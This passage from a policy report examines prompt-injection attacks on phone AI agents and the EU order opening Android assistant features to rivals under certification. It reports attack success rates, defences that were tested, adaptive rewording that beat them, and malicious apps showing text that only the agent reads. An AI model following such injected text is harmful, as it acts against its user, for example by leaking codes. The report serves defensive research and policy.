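| Longer reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1%, 60.0% | 33.6%, 29.1% |

Reflection gave modest protection without reducing the number of tasks completed. With longer reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed ten fewer of the 110 tasks and was no safer. Using a better model helped more than either defence. The full GPT-5, without reflection, had an attack rate of 16.4% and completed 56.4% of the tasks, the best result on both measures.

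Instructing agents to ignore irrelevant notifications made very little difference. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent that received both screenshots and text. It completed 61% of tasks normally, 39% under attack, and 40% under attack with the instruction. Agents that received only screenshots or only text did slightly worse with the instruction than without it. The researchers did not report how the instruction affected performance when there was no attack.

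Liu and colleagues tried training a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to resist misleading text. Ordinary training on phone tasks raised its accuracy without attacks from 32% to 50%, but also raised the share of attacks that misled it from 28% to 46%. When the training also included attacks paired with the correct responses, accuracy without attacks was 51% and 33% of attacks misled the model. Including attacks therefore undid most of the increase in successful attacks, but not all of it, without reducing accuracy on ordinary tasks.

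A separate model could also check each screen for suspicious content. In a test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini flagged 98% of misleading pop-ups but only 38% of screens where the attack text fitted the app's normal layout. It also flagged 10% of harmless screens. At that rate, a user would get roughly three false alarms in a task of about 28 steps, the average length of the tasks from which Jin and colleagues built their tests.

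Some weaknesses have ordinary software fixes that shouldn't affect how well an agent works. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent MobA avoided the screenshot tampering because it sent images to the computer without saving them on the phone. Open-AutoGLM encoded text so it couldn't run as a command. These fixes stop a malicious app from interfering with the agent's connections, but they don't help the model detect a misleading product description.

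None of these tests of defences used attacks that adapted to the defence. Revised wording raised the attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro from 7% to 85%, so a determined attacker could probably cancel out gains as small as those from reflection.

Several of the researchers recommend asking the user before an agent does something risky. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can fail if the model decides when to ask, because a misleading screen can make a dangerous step look routine. They want the check to depend on the action itself, such as sending a message or deleting data. None of the researchers measured how many attacks these checks would stop or how often they would interrupt the user.

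## Should rival assistants get the same access as Gemini?

Rival assistants should probably get the same access as Gemini, provided that they and Gemini have to pass the same realistic attack tests. A third-party agent currently needs accessibility access to operate other apps, which exposes much more of the phone than the channel built for Gemini. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open that channel and ten other Android features to rivals, nearly all of it by August 2027. Google has appealed, arguing that the order endangers users. The order's safety will depend largely on a certification scheme whose terms Google has not yet published.

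### What the Commission ordered

The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that places extra obligations on the largest digital platforms. It requires Google to give other companies free access to the Android features that its own services use. The July order sets out how Google must do this for AI services. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the order is legally binding, but this type of proceeding doesn't examine whether Google has broken the law and can't end in a fine.

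About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. The European Commission found that Google kept many of the features that make an assistant useful, including operating other apps and starting by voice, almost entirely for Gemini. Bruegel (2026), an economics think tank in Brussels, adds that most people carry only one phone. A company without proper access to that phone has no other good way to reach the phone's owner.

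Gemini could not yet operate apps in the EU in June 2026, so the Commission apparently acted before Google had offered that feature there.

Google has to provide the access on other manufacturers' phones as well as its own. It can't require users to make a rival their default assistant before the rival gets the access. When Gemini gets a new function within one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time. Google also can't add unnecessary friction, such as cumbersome settings. That could conflict with Android's malware defences, many of which rely on friction, such as the greyed-out switch that stops a sideloaded app from getting accessibility access. But the order rules out only unnecessary obstacles, so Google could presumably keep any warning that it also shows for Gemini.

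The deadline is the release of Android 18, or 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at the same time. The Commission's April draft had set dates in early 2027, according to *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on Wolters Kluwer's competition-law blog.

### Five features with certification and six without

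For five of the 11 features, Google may require an assistant to meet privacy and security standards before it gets access:

| Feature | What an assistant can do with it | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Screen automation | Operate other apps by imitating taps and typing | Yes |
| Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
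| System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth or Do Not Disturb | Yes |
| Centralised access to apps' data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and have agreed to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make unprompted suggestions based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
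| Long press on the home button | Open when the user holds the button | No |
| Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own wake phrase, even with the display off | No |
| System-level on-device models | Use the AI models that come with Android | No |
| On-device model implementation | Run its own AI models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user is not looking at it | No |

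It mostly makes sense that an assistant needs certification to operate an app or send a message, but not to open when someone holds a button.

Access to ambient data is harder to justify. An app that receives the live contents of the screen can read much of what a trojan reads through accessibility access, and background execution could let it keep reading while the user does something else. The app couldn't tap anything, but a thief who already has the victim's password needs only to see her one-time code. The Commission says rivals will face the same rules on consent and awareness as Google. It doesn't say whether Android will hide one-time codes from these apps, as Android has done during screen sharing since Android 15.

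Google can still protect the six uncertified features in other ways. The Digital Markets Act allows strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity. Hiding one-time codes from every assistant's view of the screen, including Gemini's, seems easy to defend on those grounds.

#### Reading notifications

The Commission did not list notification access among the 11 features, and had little reason to, because Google doesn't reserve it for Gemini. Any app can request the permission, and the Google app also needs the user to grant it. A rival can therefore read notifications aloud without certification, now and after August 2027.

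The scheme doesn't cover part of the problem that SafeBreach demonstrated. A message that made Gemini open a window relied on Gemini's ability to act, and a rival would often need certification for comparable abilities. But Gemini could also tell a driver that her manager had asked for documents when he hadn't, and a rival could make the same mistake with notification access alone.

One-time codes might be an exception. It is unclear whether Gemini receives the codes that Android hides from most apps, but if it does, a rival could argue that equal access includes them. The argument's success would probably depend on whether notifications count as part of context-aware intelligence, which includes screen contents and sensor data but is not limited to them.

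### Who certifies a rival

Google and independent organisations will both certify assistants. Google has to publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 so that the Commission and other companies can comment. The final terms are due by 1 May, when Google must also begin accepting applications. Each assessment can take no more than four weeks, so a company that applies at once should have an answer about two months before the August deadline. Google had apparently not published a draft by early December 2026.

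The order already contains some criteria, which Wolters Kluwer quotes. An assistant has to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include indirect prompt injection. Its developer has to keep up with new weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for checking how well the assistant resists attacks. The assistant also has to reason well enough to work out what the user wants and act on it autonomously. Google can't add commercial conditions, such as a share of the rival's revenue.

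Wolters Kluwer's main criticism is that nobody can measure criteria like these the way they can check an app's permissions. Deciding what counts as "adequately hardened" takes judgement, and Google will do much of the judging of its own competitors. It approves the independent certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. The five features are also the ones a rival most needs to compete with Gemini.

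The criticism of the wording is right, but researchers have shown how to measure resistance to attack. A certifier could give an assistant a set of tasks, place misleading text in the apps, and count how often the assistant follows it. The results would depend heavily on the choice of attacks, since Jin and colleagues misled agents far more often with text revised for each agent than with fixed text. A scheme that used only fixed text would certify assistants that a determined attacker could easily mislead.

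A certifier also should not treat advanced reasoning as a sign of safety, because the revised wording misled Gemini 3.1 Pro as easily as it misled a much smaller model.

Google should also have to put Gemini through the test and publish the result. The Commission requires the conditions to be objective and non-discriminatory, but rivals can't tell whether they are without knowing how Gemini scores. If Gemini failed, the fair response would be to restrict it as well.

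Updates are another difficulty. The Etinu billing-fraud apps became malicious only after they had passed Google Play's review, and an honest company could accidentally weaken its assistant by switching to a new model. The Commission's timetable covers the assessment of an application, but its explanation of the scheme doesn't mention a new assessment after a major update, which the draft terms should require.

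#### Suspending an assistant

Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the five features if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has engaged in practices that could cause immediate harm to users. Wolters Kluwer objects that the order doesn't explain how strong the evidence must be, and compares the power to Play Protect, which has sometimes disabled harmless apps by mistake.

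Some power of this kind is necessary, because stopping a certified assistant that steals passwords shouldn't require waiting for a court. The wording fits that case well, since the assistant's maker would be doing the harm, but it fits less well if the maker is honest and a stranger's message has misled the assistant. Google took 89 days to confirm a fix for Gemini's notification flaw, and a rival with a similar flaw could reasonably ask for the same amount of time. A three-month suspension could drive away many of its users.

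Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether Google is treating rivals fairly. The draft would have required Google to supply a publishable version of every progress report. The final order requires one only for the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. The final order also often specifies what a rival must be able to do, but not the software interface Google must provide. Wolters Kluwer points out that the Commission will then have to test whether a rival's assistant works as well as Gemini, which takes more staff than checking that an interface exists.

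### Google's objection and the Commission's reply

On the day of the decision, Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* said that assistants already get access to Android safely because phone makers play "a key role in vetting them". Google argued that the order would give outside apps powerful permissions without that vetting. It had warned earlier that deeper access for rivals could make fraud and cyberattacks easier, according to Android Authority's *Google swears (again) that data-sharing rules will help scammers*.

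Phone makers' vetting keeps trojans out of Computer Control, because a scammer can't talk a victim into granting it to an app she has just downloaded. This is the strictest restriction on these permissions so far, but it has also kept out honest rival assistants.

Google's objection is weakest for the five features with certification, because Google will help decide who gets them. The Commission seems to have added the certification scheme partly in answer to such concerns. Wolters Kluwer describes the scheme as new in the final order and as a retreat from the Commission's position in a March 2025 decision about Apple. In that decision, the Commission said a platform can't refuse access just because it distrusts another company, since nobody else can verify whether the distrust is justified. Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely reason for the change is that the Commission considers AI agents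 riskier than the headphones, watches and other devices in the Apple case.

The objection is stronger for ambient data, where Google can't require certification. *European Commission*, a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, raises a similar concern about the microphone, camera and background activity. It compares the likely result to ordinary computers, where many people don't know which programs are running in the background. But the post goes too far in saying that Google can't apply any checks or oversight to rival assistants, since the certification scheme provides both.

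The Commission responds that users will decide which assistants to install and which features each can use, that Google can require certification for the most sensitive features, and that existing EU privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says*).

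Consent is the weakest part of this answer, because victims of banking trojans also consented, often after Android had shown them a severe warning. Existing law does little to deter thieves, who are already breaking it, but it is more useful against a legitimate company that is careless with messages or uses them to target advertising, because such a company can be found and has something to lose.

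One of those laws, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, may also conflict with the order. *The DMA Compliance Trap*, an April 2026 briefing from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, argues that the Act requires products to grant only the minimum access necessary, whereas the Commission wants Google to open Android's deepest features. The briefing predates the final order. The two requirements can probably coexist for screen automation, because Computer Control already limits an assistant to the apps it needs for one task, but a continuous view of the screen is harder to describe as the minimum.

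Tech Policy Press describes the security argument as central to a months-long lobbying campaign by Google and Apple to protect their businesses. It predicts that the measures will let people choose among assistants, including ones designed for children or for privacy. Google clearly has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out, but the risks are still real. Researchers with no such interest have found that most phone agents are easy to mislead.

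#### The appeal

Google confirmed on 29 September 2026 that it was challenging the order, and a separate one about sharing search data, at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. It argues that the orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). It also says that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). The "irreversible harm" in the Euronews headline refers to people's search queries, not to assistants, as *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) shows.

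An appeal does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it, so Google still has to meet the deadlines in the meantime.

### Would an official channel reduce the use of accessibility access?

Android has replaced accessibility access with a narrower permission before. Since 2013, apps such as Tasker have been able to read notifications without seeing the whole screen. This reduced what honest apps could see, but it also gave criminals another permission to ask for, which they later used to steal one-time codes.

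Screen automation should be harder to abuse in this way. Anyone could write an app that asked for notification access, and Google Play didn't review such apps specially. To use screen automation, a thief would have to get an assistant certified, under conditions meant to test both the assistant and its developer. Some criminals may try this, since they got many malicious apps through Google Play's review. But there should be far fewer assistants than apps, so certifiers have a better chance of examining each one properly.

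Most thieves would probably not bother to seek the same access as Gemini, because the order would still let them ask for accessibility access. But it could make those requests look more suspicious. At present, a fake assistant can ask for the same accessibility access that a real third-party agent needs. If real agents stop needing it, banks and Google can tell people that an assistant asking for "full control" of the phone is probably a fraud.

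Google could then limit accessibility access more strictly. It backed down in 2017 because useful apps depended on the access, and it presumably leaves Advanced Protection off by default partly for the same reason. Third-party agents would lose little if they could use Computer Control instead, but Tasker and some password managers would still have a problem.

The main danger is that more people will use agents that strangers can mislead. An attacker can send a message or post a product description without certification, and only needs the victim to have an assistant that reads it and can do something the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues showed that a malicious app can display text that an agent reads but its user can't see, so a trojan that fails to get accessibility access might try to mislead a certified assistant into tapping the screen for it.

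How much damage a misled agent can do depends on its access. With accessibility access, it could open almost any app on the phone, including the bank's, whereas with Computer Control, Android would confine it to at most six apps that the user has allowed. The change would be a clear improvement for people who already use a third-party agent, but it would add a new risk for those who start using one only because it has become easier.

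Having several assistants might make large attacks harder, because an attacker who has learned to mislead Gemini may have to start again for each rival. But attackers could also target whichever popular assistant has the weakest defences. Users can't compare the assistants' defences unless certifiers publish the test results. Publishing them would also give companies a reason to compete on security.

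App developers will have some control, because an app has to choose to offer tasks or data to assistants. A bank, for example, can decline to offer payments. But according to Daring Fireball's reading of the order, an app can't admit Gemini and refuse its rivals. A messaging company that trusts only one assistant might therefore support none. Assistants would then have to fall back on screen automation, which doesn't need the developer's agreement and gives them more ways to make mistakes.

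All of this assumes rivals will use the access. Daring Fireball says they probably won't, because it will exist only on Android and only in the EU. Apple had to let other companies build their own browser engines for iPhones in the EU, but none has released one. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since building a browser engine for one region is a huge job, and companies such as OpenAI already have assistants that can operate software. Daring Fireball also suggests Google could withdraw Gemini's deeper features from Europe instead of sharing them, though it says the order probably doesn't allow this.

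The order doesn't require Google to open the channel to rivals outside the EU. Unless Google does so voluntarily, a third-party agent in India or the United States will still need accessibility access after August 2027 to order a coffee.
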